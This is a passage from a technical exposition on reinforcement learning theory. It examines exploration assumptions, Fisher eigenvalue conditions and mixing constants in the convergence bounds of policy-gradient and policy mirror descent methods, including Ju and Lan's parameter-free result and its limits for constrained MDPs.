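In Ju and Lan's main theorem, the sample bound is proportional to $1/((1-\bar\rho)\,\underline\nu\,\varepsilon^2)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the largest mixing rate and $\underline\nu$ the smallest stationary floor over the whole run. One bad iterate is therefore enough to raise the bound for the entire run. The two extremes can even come from different iterates. Suppose one iterate leaves each state with probability 0.99, and another leaves the dock with probability 0.99 and the aisle with probability 0.01. Each has a constant of 100, but the theorem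 combines the first one's mixing rate with the second one's floor, which gives 5,000. (Ju and Lan go on to replace both quantities with constants of a single exploring optimal policy.)

### Trying every action does not reach every state

A lower limit on action probabilities guarantees very little exploration in a long chain of states. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with $N$ states, where only the "forward" action leads to the next state and any other action takes the robot out of the corridor for the rest of the run. To get from the entrance to the last state, the robot has to move forward $N$ times in a row. If it does so with probability $p$ each time, its chance of success is $p^N$.

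With $N=20$ and $p=0.5$, the chance is about one in 1.05 million. With $p=0.1$, as for a robot choosing uniformly among ten actions, it is one in $10^{20}$, and the expected wait at a thousand runs per second is about three billion years. Every action in every visited state has a substantial probability, but the data contain nothing about the end of the corridor. If the only reward is there and the robot stays there after reaching it, the mismatch ratio at the last state is exactly $p^{-N}$.

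A learner can solve the corridor in at most $20\times 10=200$ runs if it remembers which actions worked, retraces its path and tries one new action at the frontier in each run. Ju and Lan note that the well-known episodic methods avoid such constants by adding a bonus to under-explored actions and by restarting. The number of runs is exponential for learners that rely on the current policy to produce the right sequence by chance.

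The same effect appears in rates. Ju and Lan cite a bound for a Q-learning-type method of order $\lambda^{-b}\varepsilon^{-2}$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest action probability of any iterate and $b\ge 2$ depends only on the problem. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, a learner can ensure $\lambda\ge\varepsilon/|\mathcal{A}|$ by acting uniformly at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The bound then no longer depends on the run, but its order in $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon^{-(2+b)}$, which is at best $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

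### Fisher non-degeneracy and transfer error

Policies with general parameters, such as neural networks, call for a condition on the parameters themselves. The Fisher information matrix of a policy is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)^{\top}\big].$$

The relaxed condition from the previous section, in Ni and Kamgarpour, requires every non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix to be at least some $\mu_F>0$. Full Fisher non-degeneracy requires this of all eigenvalues. Ni and Kamgarpour list Bai and colleagues (2023) among those who assume the full condition for constrained problems.

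The condition turns a small gradient into a guarantee of near-optimality. Without constraints, the argument starts by fitting the advantages with a linear function of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The best fit on the current policy's data is

$$A^\theta(s,a)\approx(1-\gamma)\,w^{\top}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s),\qquad w=F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla V(\theta).$$

The performance difference lemma requires the average advantage under the optimal policy's visitation distribution, so the fit has to hold there too. The transfer error is the mean squared error of the fit under $d^*$, and the proof assumes that it is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ for every $\theta$ it considers. If $\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|$ never exceeds $M_g$, substituting the fit into the lemma yields

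$$V^*-V(\theta)\le\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+M_g\|w\|\le\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{M_g}{\mu_F}\|\nabla V(\theta)\|.$$

The relaxed form is enough for the last step because the gradient always lies in the span of the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a similar inequality for their log-barrier objective.

Both constants concern exploration, but in different ways. The transfer error measures how well what the learner fits on its own data carries over to the states that the optimal policy visits. Ni and Kamgarpour bound it by the fitting error on the current policy's data times the starting-distribution version of the mismatch ratio. They argue that a richer parameterisation reduces the transfer error, but their proof shows only that it reduces this upper bound.

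A softmax policy with one parameter for each state-action pair can fit the advantages exactly, so its transfer error is zero and the only remaining difficulty is $\mu_F$. Ni and Kamgarpour show (Fact 4.6) that softmax policies never satisfy full Fisher non-degeneracy, and that even the relaxed form fails as the policies approach determinism. Full non-degeneracy fails because adding the same number to all parameters of a state leaves the policy unchanged, so $F$ has a zero eigenvalue. The relaxed form fails because, if every state has an action with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the eigenvalues of $F$ sum to less than $4\epsilon+4\epsilon^2$. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a similar result for log-linear and neural softmax policies.

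The smallest case takes two lines. With one state and two actions of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the two gradients of $\log\pi$ are $(1-p)(1,-1)$ and $-p\,(1,-1)$. Weighting their outer products by $p$ and $1-p$ gives

$$F=\big[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\big]\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0 and $2p(1-p)$. The non-zero one is 0.5 for a fair coin, 0.0198 at $p=0.99$ and 0.002 at $p=0.999$.

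With several states, each state's part of the matrix is also multiplied by the share of time spent there. The eigenvalues for the robot are therefore $2d_\theta(s)\,p_s(1-p_s)$, where $p_s$ is the probability of crossing from state $s$. A state can lower $\mu_F$ because the policy rarely visits it or hardly varies its actions there. One action with probability close to 0 or 1 in one state is enough to make $\mu_F$ small, even if the policy is far from deterministic elsewhere. If there are $k$ actions and one of them has probability $p$ in state $s$, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at most $\frac{k}{k-1}d_\theta(s)\,p(1-p)$.

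The constants can differ sharply for the same policy. The table below compares four policies for the robot. Stay-out is the optimal policy here because there is no safety constraint. The second column gives the longer of the two expected waits to leave a state.

| Probability of leaving dock / aisle | Expected wait (steps) | $1/((1-\rho_t)\underline\nu_t)$ | Mismatch ratio | Smallest non-zero Fisher eigenvalue |
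|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 / 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 56 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.002 |

The policy in the last row is nearly optimal. Its mismatch ratio is close to 1 because it already visits the states that the optimal policy visits. But its Fisher eigenvalue is the worst of the four, and its mixing constant is as bad as that of the robot that rarely leaves its dock. An assumption about mixing or Fisher eigenvalues, like a floor on action probabilities, can therefore fail because training succeeds.

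This difficulty remains even though constraints can force an optimal policy to randomise. The linear program for a CMDP with $S$ states and $m$ constraints has an optimal solution in which at most $S+m$ shares $d(s,a)$ are positive. If that solution visits every state, it randomises in at most $m$ of them. With one constraint and a thousand states, such a solution takes only one action in each of at least 999 states. The robot's optimal policy from the first section fits this pattern, since it always leaves the dock and randomises only in the aisle.

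Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the parameters to a closed and bounded set, which keeps softmax policies away from determinism. Like the 0.05 limit on the robot's action probabilities, this restriction may exclude the best policy. For continuous actions, they point to Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance, which satisfy full non-degeneracy when the mean responds to the parameters in enough directions. Such a policy always adds noise, so it cannot become deterministic.

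### Exponential time with exact gradients

A bad constant in an upper bound does not prove that an algorithm is slow, because the bound may be loose. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that one basic method, plain gradient ascent on the parameters of a softmax policy, can indeed be slow.

A year earlier, as they recount, Mei and colleagues had proved that this method reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ in a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. That looks fast, but the bound also contains the square of

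$$C=\Big(\inf_{s}\inf_{t}\pi_t(a^*(s)|s)\Big)^{-1},$$

where $a^*(s)$ is the optimal action in state $s$. If any iterate gives an optimal action a probability of only 0.001, then $C$ is at least 1,000 and the bound grows by a factor of at least a million. The gradients are exact and involve no chance, so the problem, the step size and the starting policy together determine $C$. But computing it in advance would in general amount to running the algorithm.

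Li and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which the method really is that slow. Each state has at most three actions, the initial policy is uniform, and the method receives exact gradients. For $\gamma>0.96$, a sufficiently large number of states $S$ and a step size $\eta<(1-\gamma)^2/5$, it needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,S^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The number of states is raised to a power that is itself exponential in the effective horizon.

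Neither sampling error nor poor state coverage contributes to the slow convergence. Li and colleagues used a uniform starting distribution, which keeps their mismatch coefficient at or below $S$. A low mismatch coefficient therefore does not ensure fast convergence.

A one-step problem shows how a small action probability slows the method down. One action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the good action has probability $p$. One gradient step raises the log-odds of the good action by $2\eta\,p(1-p)$, so a rare good action's probability grows very slowly even when its value is known exactly. With $\eta=0.1$, reaching $p=0.5$ takes about 540 updates from $p=0.01$ and about 50,000 from $p=0.0001$.

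Delays of this kind can compound when the value of an early action depends on what the policy does later. Li and colleagues arranged the main states of their problem in a chain and proved that each state's convergence time is at least on the order of the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Ignoring constant factors, a convergence time of 1,000 updates at the start of the chain would grow to at least about $6\times10^{22}$ updates ten states later.

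The result concerns problems without constraints, but it extends to some constrained methods. If every policy strictly satisfies an added constraint, the multiplier in a primal-dual method that starts it at zero stays at zero. If the method updates its policy with plain softmax gradients, it makes the same updates as it would without the constraint and takes just as long.

Researchers have since found ways around the slowdown, although the lower bound for the plain method still stands. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* summarises the main ones. A later proof extended the $1/\varepsilon$ rate to any constant step size but did not remove the troublesome constant. Changing the parameterisation helps more. Hadamard policy gradient, an alternative to softmax, converges linearly, which means that the error shrinks at least geometrically with the number of updates. Softmax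 policy gradient also converges linearly with entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for randomness and so changes the problem slightly.

Earlier work had shown that the natural policy gradient, which moves along $F^{-1}\nabla V$ instead of $\nabla V$, needs only on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates with exact gradients, whatever the number of states. In the one-step problem, each natural-gradient update raises the log odds by $\eta$ regardless of $p$, so it takes 46 updates from $p=0.01$ and 92 from $p=0.0001$. Li and colleagues offer this contrast with the ordinary gradient as an explanation for the practical success of natural-gradient methods.

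The optimisation then no longer depends on the exploration constant, but the dependence reappears when the learner has to estimate $F^{-1}\nabla V$ from data. The current policy generates those data, which contain the least information about directions in which $F$ is nearly zero.

### Ergodicity in average-reward problems

Theorems for average-reward CMDPs tend to assume that every policy explores. In these problems, a policy's value is its long-run average reward per step, without discounting, and the constraint also applies to a long-run average. What happens in the first thousand steps doesn't affect either average, so a proof has to control the process's long-run behavior.

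In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) assume that the CMDP is ergodic, meaning that under every policy the robot can get from any state to any other and its visits to states don't follow a fixed cycle. To their knowledge, most work on average-reward problems with general policy parameters makes the same assumption, including the 2024 constrained result by Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal that they improve on.

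For each policy, Xu and colleagues define the mixing time as the number of steps after which the state distribution is within 1/4 of the stationary distribution from every starting state. The constant $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ is the largest mixing time over all policy parameters. When the learner knows $\tau_{\text{mix}}$, both the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation fall as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors and the approximation errors of the policy class and value estimates. The earlier rate was $T^{-1/5}$. The new rate matches the known lower bound for problems without constraints.

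A learner that does not know $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ can still achieve a rate of $T^{-(0.5-\epsilon)}$, for any small $\epsilon>0$, by drawing trajectory lengths at random from a distribution that does not depend on the mixing time. Occasional long trajectories correct the bias of the short ones, so the estimate has the same bias as a long average but uses a small fraction of the samples. However, the theorem applies only when $T$ is at least about $\tau_{\text{mix}}^{2/\epsilon}$.

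That threshold rises very quickly. Suppose the robot's action probabilities never fall below 0.05, which makes every remaining policy ergodic. If distance is measured as half the sum of absolute differences, $\tau_{\text{mix}}=7$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee begins after about 5.8 million steps for a rate of $T^{-0.25}$, and after about $8\times10^{16}$ for a rate of $T^{-0.4}$. A user who does not know $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ also cannot tell when $T$ has passed the threshold.

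Without the limit of 0.05, the shuttle policy and the policy of never leaving the dock would be allowed, and neither is ergodic. Excluding only non-ergodic policies would not guarantee a finite $\tau_{\text{mix}}$. If every action probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, each policy is ergodic, but $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ is infinite because the probabilities can be arbitrarily small. Xu and colleagues infer from ergodicity that $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ is finite. With finitely many states and actions, this inference is sound if "every policy" includes the deterministic ones.

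They also impose three conditions uniformly over the policy parameters. Full Fisher non-degeneracy and a bounded transfer error are two of them. The third concerns the features $\phi(s)$ from which the learner builds its value estimates. It requires a constant $\lambda>0$ such that, for every policy and every weight vector $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x^\top\phi(s)\,\big(\phi(s)-\phi(s')\big)^{\top}x\big]\ge\lambda\|x\|^2,$$

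where $s'$ is the state after $s$. This ensures that data from any policy can determine all the weights. If some non-zero $x$ gives every state the same value, however, the left-hand side is zero and the condition fails. One weight per state is such a case.

As stated, the theorem does not cover a table of state values. It also does not cover a softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair, because such a policy fails full Fisher non-degeneracy. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* remarks more generally that assumptions such as the non-degeneracy of the policy often do not apply to the tabular setting.

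Ergodicity is also a problem for safety because it implies that no mistake is permanent. However badly a robot acts, it will eventually return to every state. A robot that can fall down a flight of stairs and cannot climb back up violates this assumption under every policy. In an episodic problem, someone carries the robot back to the top before the next run, but an average-reward problem is a single continuing run without resets.

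## Assuming only that one optimal policy explores

A learner can find a good policy without every policy exploring. Ju and Lan assume only that one optimal policy explores, and prove that the policies visited in training then explore too. Their result covers unconstrained problems with finitely many states and actions, where the learner minimises a discounted cost of between 0 and 1 per step and learns from a single unbroken stream of data. For the robot, the cost of a step is one minus its reward.

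The only assumption about the problem, Assumption 3.2, is that some deterministic optimal policy $\pi^*$ has three properties. It can get from any state to any other, it spends at least a share $\nu^*>0$ of its time in each state in the long run, and it has a mixing rate $\rho^*<1$, with $C^*$ as the constant $C$ in the earlier definition.

The robot in the earlier sections fails this test, because its optimal policy without the constraint never returns to the dock. It would pass if each attempt to leave the dock succeeded with probability 0.375 and a robot trying to stay in the aisle were sent back to the dock with probability 0.125 at each step. The best policy would still be to leave the dock and stay out, but the robot would spend a quarter of its time in the dock. The distance between its state distribution and the stationary distribution would halve at every step, so $\nu^*=0.25$ and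 $\rho^*=0.5$.

### How optimal actions stay likely

The first half of the proof comes from Li and Lan's *Policy Mirror Descent Inherently Explores Action Space* (2023). They asked whether a policy-gradient learner with a single stream of data must deliberately try random actions. Earlier methods without this exploration needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ or $1/\varepsilon^{16}$ samples, which Li and Lan reduced to $1/\varepsilon^2$. They still assumed that every policy iterate mixes and visits every state, but nothing about action probabilities.

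Both papers use policy mirror descent. In each state, the learner picks the next policy by solving

$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot|s)=\arg\min_{u}\Big\{\eta\sum_a \tilde Q_t(s,a)\,u(a)+D(u,\pi_t(\cdot|s))\Big\},$$

where $\tilde Q_t(s,a)$ estimates the cost of taking action $a$ and then following $\pi_t$, $\eta$ is the step size, and the divergence $D$ penalises moving far from the current action probabilities. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, this is the multiply-and-rescale update described earlier, applied to costs.

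To estimate $\tilde Q_t$, the learner follows $\pi_t$ and adds up the discounted costs from the first visit to each state-action pair onward. If an action's probability is below a threshold, the learner discards the data on that action and sets its estimate to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible cost. An exploration bonus would instead make rarely tried actions look attractive.

This entry is harmless for a bad action, because it only exaggerates the cost of an action the learner should avoid anyway. It could be disastrous for an optimal action, because once the action's probability fell below the threshold, the learner would assign it the maximum cost at every update, regardless of the data. The proof therefore has to show that no action of $\pi^*$ ever has a probability below the threshold.

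It does so by tracking the divergence from the current policy to $\pi^*$. Up to constants, each update satisfies

$$\eta(1-\gamma)\big[V^{\pi_t}(s)-V^{\pi^*}(s)\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{q\sim d^*_s}\big[D(\pi^*,\pi_t)(q)-D(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1})(q)\big]+\frac{\eta^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\eta\cdot\text{noise},$$

where $V$ is now a cost and $d^*_s$ is the visitation distribution of $\pi^*$ from state $s$. No policy costs less than $\pi^*$, so the left-hand side is never negative. The average divergence can therefore grow only through the last two terms. With $k$ updates and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt k$, the squared terms add up to a constant, and so does the noise if the estimates have little bias. The divergence in any one state is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average, because a run that starts in $s$ spends at least a share $1-\gamma$ of its time there.

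Bounding the divergence $D$ keeps the optimal action's probability $x$ away from zero, by an amount that depends on the choice of $D$. The KL divergence to a deterministic policy is $\ln(1/x)$, so a bound of $B$ gives only $x\ge e^{-B}$. The Tsallis divergence is built from $-\sum_a u(a)^p$ with an index $p$ between 0 and 1. With $p=1/2$ it grows like $1/\sqrt{x}$, so a bound of $B$ keeps $x$ above a value of order $1/B^2$.

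With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, Li and Lan's floors are about $10^{-6}$ for KL and $3\times10^{-4}$ for Tsallis. At $\gamma=0.99$, they are about $6\times10^{-61}$ for KL and $3\times10^{-6}$ for Tsallis.

Those floors apply to a version that averages many trajectories at each update and has a rate of $1/\varepsilon^4$. To reach $1/\varepsilon^2$, Li and Lan use one trajectory per update. Each estimate is then noisy, and the proof has to deal with a circular dependence. The estimates have little bias only while the optimal actions remain likely, and those actions remain likely only while the accumulated noise is small. Li and Lan therefore define a second running total of the noise, which stops adding terms as soon as the real total gets too large. A standard concentration argument shows that this second total probably stays small throughout, and the two totals are equal as long as it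 does.

The drawback is a lower floor. With two states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, a million updates and $\delta=0.01$, the floor is about $4\times10^{-8}$ for Tsallis. For KL it is about $10^{-532}$, which is too small for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

Li and Lan also analyse an estimator that divides each observed cost by the probability of the action taken. It is nearly unbiased even for rare actions, and its sample complexity grows only linearly with the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors. But its variance grows without bound as an action's probability approaches zero, and the guarantee holds only in expectation. The analysis also doesn't provide a lower bound on the probabilities of the optimal actions, which the rest of the argument needs.

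In a remark, they observe that with the truncated estimator it would be enough for one deterministic optimal policy to mix and visit every state, but they derive no rate under that weaker condition. The trajectory length in their theorem still depends on the unknown mixing constants. The guarantee covers the best of the policy iterates, which Ju and Lan note is hard to identify from data.

### From a floor on actions to every state

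Ju and Lan supply the missing rate in Proposition 3.3. Let $x$ be the smallest probability that a policy $\pi$ gives to the action of $\pi^*$ in any state. At every step, $\pi$ does what $\pi^*$ would do with probability at least $x$, so it makes the same $t$-step journey with probability at least $x^t$ times that of $\pi^*$:

$$P_\pi^{(t)}(q,s)\ge x^t\,P_{\pi^*}^{(t)}(q,s).$$

Now choose $t$ large enough for the optimal policy to have nearly forgotten its starting state. After

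$$\bar b=\Big\lceil\frac{\log(C^*/\nu^*)}{\log(1/\rho^*)}\Big\rceil$$

steps, $\pi^*$ is in each state with at least half of that state's stationary probability. It follows that $\pi$ is in any given state after $\bar b$ steps with probability at least $x^{\bar b}\nu^*/2$, wherever it started.

This has two consequences. The stationary floor of $\pi$ is at least $x^{\bar b}\nu^*/2$. The policy also mixes, because the distributions from any two starting states overlap by at least a fixed amount after every $\bar b$ steps. The proposition bounds the mixing rate by $1-\rho\ge x^{\bar b}(\nu^*)^2/(2\bar b)$. Multiplying the two bounds gives

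$$(1-\rho)\,\underline\nu\ \ge\ \frac{x^{2\bar b}(\nu^*)^3}{4\bar b}.$$

The left-hand side is the quantity whose inverse multiplied the sample bounds in the previous section, where it was a property of each policy iterate. Here it has a lower bound that depends on the iterate only through $x$, which the mirror-descent argument controls.

Exploration still relies on taking a sequence of good actions by chance, as in the corridor example, and $\bar b$ corresponds to the corridor's length. The assumption guarantees that the optimal policy travels along long corridors and that the learner has at least a small probability of following it, but it does not make those corridors easy to explore.

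### The induction and the stopping rule

The two halves depend on each other, so Ju and Lan prove them together by induction over the updates. The first policy is uniform, so every optimal action has probability $1/|\mathcal A|$. The induction hypothesis is that the probabilities of the optimal actions have stayed above the threshold up to update $t$.

1. By Proposition 3.3, $\pi_t$ reaches every state, so the learner will eventually see each pair that it has to estimate.
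2. The learner collects data until the stopping rule described earlier takes effect, which limits the bias of each estimate.
3. Actions below the threshold receive the maximum cost. By assumption none of them belongs to $\pi^*$, so this error does not push the policy away from $\pi^*$.
4. The divergence to $\pi^*$ therefore remains bounded, with high probability, and the optimal actions are still above the threshold at update $t+1$.

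The proof uses mixing only to show that the wait in step 2 is finite and to bound its length. The learner never needs a mixing constant, so Ju and Lan call the method parameter-free. The threshold, the step size and the number of updates depend on quantities the user knows: the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, and the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

### Theorem 3.5

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem gives both a bound on the final policy's error and a bound on the data used. For a problem without regularisation, and with $p=1/(2+\log(1/(1-\gamma)))$ as the Tsallis index, the number of samples is at most

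$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal A|^{2-p}\log^2(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\bar\rho)\,\underline\nu}\right)\ \le\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal A|^{2-p}\log^2(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}\cdot D_{\text{expl}}(\delta)\right).$$

The first bound, familiar from the previous section, depends on the run through $\bar\rho$ and $\underline\nu$. The second replaces them with

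$$D_{\text{expl}}(\delta)=\Big(\frac{|\mathcal A|\log(1/\delta)}{1-\gamma}\Big)^{2\bar b}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\rho^*)(\nu^*)^3},\qquad \bar b=\Big\lceil\frac{\log(8/\nu^*)}{\log(1/\rho^*)}\Big\rceil,$$

where logarithms are to base 2. Every quantity in this expression comes from the problem, from one optimal policy or from the user's choice of $\delta$. Ju and Lan believe it to be the first bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ with this property for a learner that follows its current policy in a single stream.

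The error bound is a last-iterate guarantee and covers all starting states at once. However, the final policy's shortfall is not $\varepsilon$ itself but at most

$$\varepsilon\cdot\log(4k)\cdot\log\!\big(2|\mathcal S|\log(4k)/\delta\big).$$

For a problem with two states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, setting $\varepsilon=1$ requires about 9.9 million updates and guarantees a shortfall of at most 336. This bound is vacuous, since no policy can fall short by more than 10. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0016, and so about 3.9 trillion updates. Logarithmic factors, which are easy to ignore in a rate, have a large effect here.

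### The size of $D_{\text{expl}}$

The robot in the less orderly warehouse has two actions, $\nu^*=0.25$ and $\rho^*=0.5$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the calculation is short:

- $\bar b=\log(32)/\log(2)=5$, so the exponent $2\bar b$ is 10.
- The base is $2\times6.64/0.1\approx133$, and $133^{10}\approx1.7\times10^{21}$.
- The remaining factor is $1/(0.5\times0.25^3)=128$.

The product is about $2\times10^{23}$ for a problem with two states. It grows very fast as the optimal policy mixes more slowly, because the exponent depends on $\rho^*$.

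| Change to the example | $2\bar b$ | $D_{\text{expl}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $2\times10^{23}$ |
| 10 actions instead of 2 | 10 | $2\times10^{30}$ |
| $\gamma=0.99$ instead of 0.9 | 10 | $2\times10^{33}$ |
| $\rho^*=0.8$ instead of 0.5 | 32 | $3\times10^{70}$ |
| $\rho^*=0.9$ instead of 0.5 | 66 | $9\times10^{142}$ |

These figures omit the logarithms and problem-dependent factors that the theorem's notation hides, and some of those factors are raised to the tenth power. For $\varepsilon=1$ in this example, the theorem's threshold is about $5.5\times10^{-7}$, which gives a multiplier of more than $10^{65}$ in the bound from Proposition 3.3. The threshold also shrinks as the logarithm of the number of updates grows, so the hidden factors include roughly the tenth power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

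(There is a small mismatch between the two statements as well. The proposition defines $\bar b$ with the optimal policy's own constant $C^*$, while the theorem has 8 in its place. For this robot $C^*=3$, so the proposition's formula gives an exponent of 8 and a constant of about $10^{19}$. For an optimal policy with $C^*$ above 8, the theorem's exponent could be too small.)

So a constant that is independent of the algorithm can still be extremely large, but that does not mean the problem is hard. If a policy for this robot gives each optimal action a probability of at least 0.1, the robot gets from the dock to the aisle within 27 steps on average, and back within 8. With $\bar b=5$, Proposition 3.3 gives $1/((1-\rho)\underline\nu)\le1.3\times10^{13}$.

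Much of the gap comes from using the mixing time to derive the bound. The stopping rule only requires the policy to reach each state, and the inequality behind Proposition 3.3 bounds that wait directly. At the end of every block of $\bar b$ steps, the policy is in a given state with probability at least $x^{\bar b}\nu^*/2$, so the expected wait is at most $2\bar b/(x^{\bar b}\nu^*)$. For the same policy, this bound is 4 million steps, which is still far too high, but it contains $x^{\bar b}$ where the theorem has $x^{2\bar b}$. The true wait for this robot grows only like $1/x$, because one successful attempt is enough to leave the dock.

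### What the experiments measured

Ju and Lan use a stopping rule to decide how long to follow a policy before updating it. They report that a learner using this rule needed 34 to 485 times fewer samples per policy evaluation than one that estimated the policy's mixing properties and calculated a trajectory length from them. Both learners used the same Monte Carlo estimator, with $\gamma=0.9$.

In a grid of 100 cells, where an agent has to reach a target and avoid traps, the learner with the stopping rule needed 35,000 samples per update on average, while the learner that estimated mixing needed 17 million, which gives the factor of 485. The factor of 34 comes from a randomly generated problem with 200 states and 30 actions, where the averages were 24,000 and 820,000. In a grid of 400 cells, the learner with the stopping rule needed about 4 million samples per update, while the learner that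 estimated mixing had not completed one update after 50 million.

The measured waits are evidently far shorter than $D_{\text{expl}}$ suggests. But the experiments don't test the theorem's sample bound, because they compare the resources used per update rather than the total needed to reach a given accuracy. The competing algorithm is also slow partly because its trajectory length is set conservatively. Ju and Lan tuned the algorithms' settings by grid search, whereas the point of the theorem is that its settings need no tuning.

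Two further problems show what happens when the learner cannot visit every state. In an inventory problem with 81 states, three were still unvisited after 5 million samples. In a discretised version of CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, 155,040 of the 160,000 states were unvisited after 250,000 samples. The tabular learner has to visit every state before each update, so in both problems it did no better than the uniform policy it started from. Ju and Lan included these problems as stress tests and say that Assumption 3.2 may fail in them.

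### Linear features and a weaker assumption

Their second algorithm avoids the need to visit every state in each evaluation. It represents the estimated cost of a state-action pair as a weighted sum of $d$ features, so data from one pair can inform the estimates for others. It also explores on purpose. While collecting data, the learner follows a mixed policy

$$\tilde\pi(a|s)=(1-\varepsilon_\pi)\,\pi(a|s)+\frac{\varepsilon_\pi}{|\mathcal A|},$$

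with $\varepsilon_\pi$ at most $(1-\gamma)/2$. To take one sample, it follows $\tilde\pi$ until it reaches a chosen origin state, continues for a random number of steps (about ten on average for $\gamma=0.9$) and uses the next transition to adjust the weights. The random number of steps makes the sampled state follow the discounted visitation distribution from the origin, which exists even for policies that never settle.

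With $\varepsilon_\pi=(1-\gamma)/2$, every action has a probability of at least $(1-\gamma)/(2|\mathcal A|)$, which is 0.025 for the robot. The copying argument in Proposition 3.3 then works for any policy that the learner might imitate by chance, including a randomised one. Ju and Lan note that this policy need not be optimal, and that it is enough for any exploring policy to exist. The original robot, which failed Assumption 3.2, meets this weaker condition because a fair coin toss in each state takes it to every state. The learner explores with $\tilde\pi$ while it evaluates and improves $\pi$, so the amount of exploration does not have to shrink with $\varepsilon$, and the rate remains $1/\varepsilon^2$.

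The reason for exploring on purpose is the approximation error. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ be the largest error of the best available fit at any policy iterate. The final shortfall is then at most

$$\Big[\varepsilon+\frac{36\,\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}{1-\gamma}\Big]\Big(\log\frac{8k|\mathcal S|}{\delta}\Big)^2.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, the features' error is multiplied by 360, not counting logarithmic factors. If $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}\le(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/36$, the learner can follow $\pi$ itself on the way to each sample and explore only when choosing the last action.

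The algorithm also needs a lower bound $\underline w$ on how often sampling visits each state-action pair, and the sample bound contains $1/\underline w^5$. If the learner draws the origin state uniformly at random, $\underline w=(1-\gamma)^2/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$ is always valid, but the learner may then have to reach every state again. With a fixed origin, the guaranteed value of $\underline w$ again contains a power of $\bar b$. For the constants in the robot calculation, this value is about $6\times10^{-11}$, so $1/\underline w^5$ is about $10^{51}$.

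Ju and Lan propose a way to avoid relying on that value. The learner starts with $\underline w=1$, runs the algorithm, and estimates an "advantage gap" that bounds the policy's distance from optimal from above and below, up to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the gap is too large, the learner halves $\underline w$ and tries again. The loop ends as long as the approximation error is small enough.

### Obstacles in constrained problems

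None of this covers a CMDP. The first obstacle is that Assumption 3.2 requires a deterministic optimal policy. No deterministic policy reaches the original robot's best safe value of 5, so the assumption fails no matter how thoroughly the robot explores.

Parts of the argument still hold when the optimal policy is randomised. If the optimal policy gives an action probability $u$, a bounded Tsallis divergence with $p=1/2$ still keeps that action's probability above a floor, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $u^2$. The robot's optimal policy stays in the aisle with probability 1/9, so the floor would be about 81 times lower than if it always stayed there. The copying argument also works as before. But the threshold has to lie below the floor, and a user who doesn't know $u$ cannot set it. A slight change to the constraint can also make $u$ arbitrarily small, because the optimal policy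 shifts gradually from one action to another as the limit moves.

A deeper problem is that the inequality bounding the divergence requires that no policy be better than $\pi^*$. In a CMDP, a policy that violates the constraint may earn more reward than $\pi^*$. Stay-out, for example, earns 9, while the constrained optimum earns 5. The left-hand side of the inequality is then negative, and the divergence to $\pi^*$ can grow without limit. Adding the constraint to the objective with a suitable weight repairs the inequality. For the robot that weight is 1/2, but $V_0+\tfrac12V_1$ then equals 5 under every policy, so the updates no longer favour safe policies over unsafe ones.

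Ju and Lan mention that the regulariser in their algorithm, a convex penalty on the action probabilities in each state, can model barrier functions for constrained MDPs. This penalty can keep the robot from choosing an action too often in a given state. But whether a policy satisfies an expected long-run constraint depends on what it does in every state. For example, always leaving the dock is safe if the robot returns from the aisle with probability 8/9 but unsafe if it stays there, and a penalty on the action probabilities at the dock is the same in both cases.

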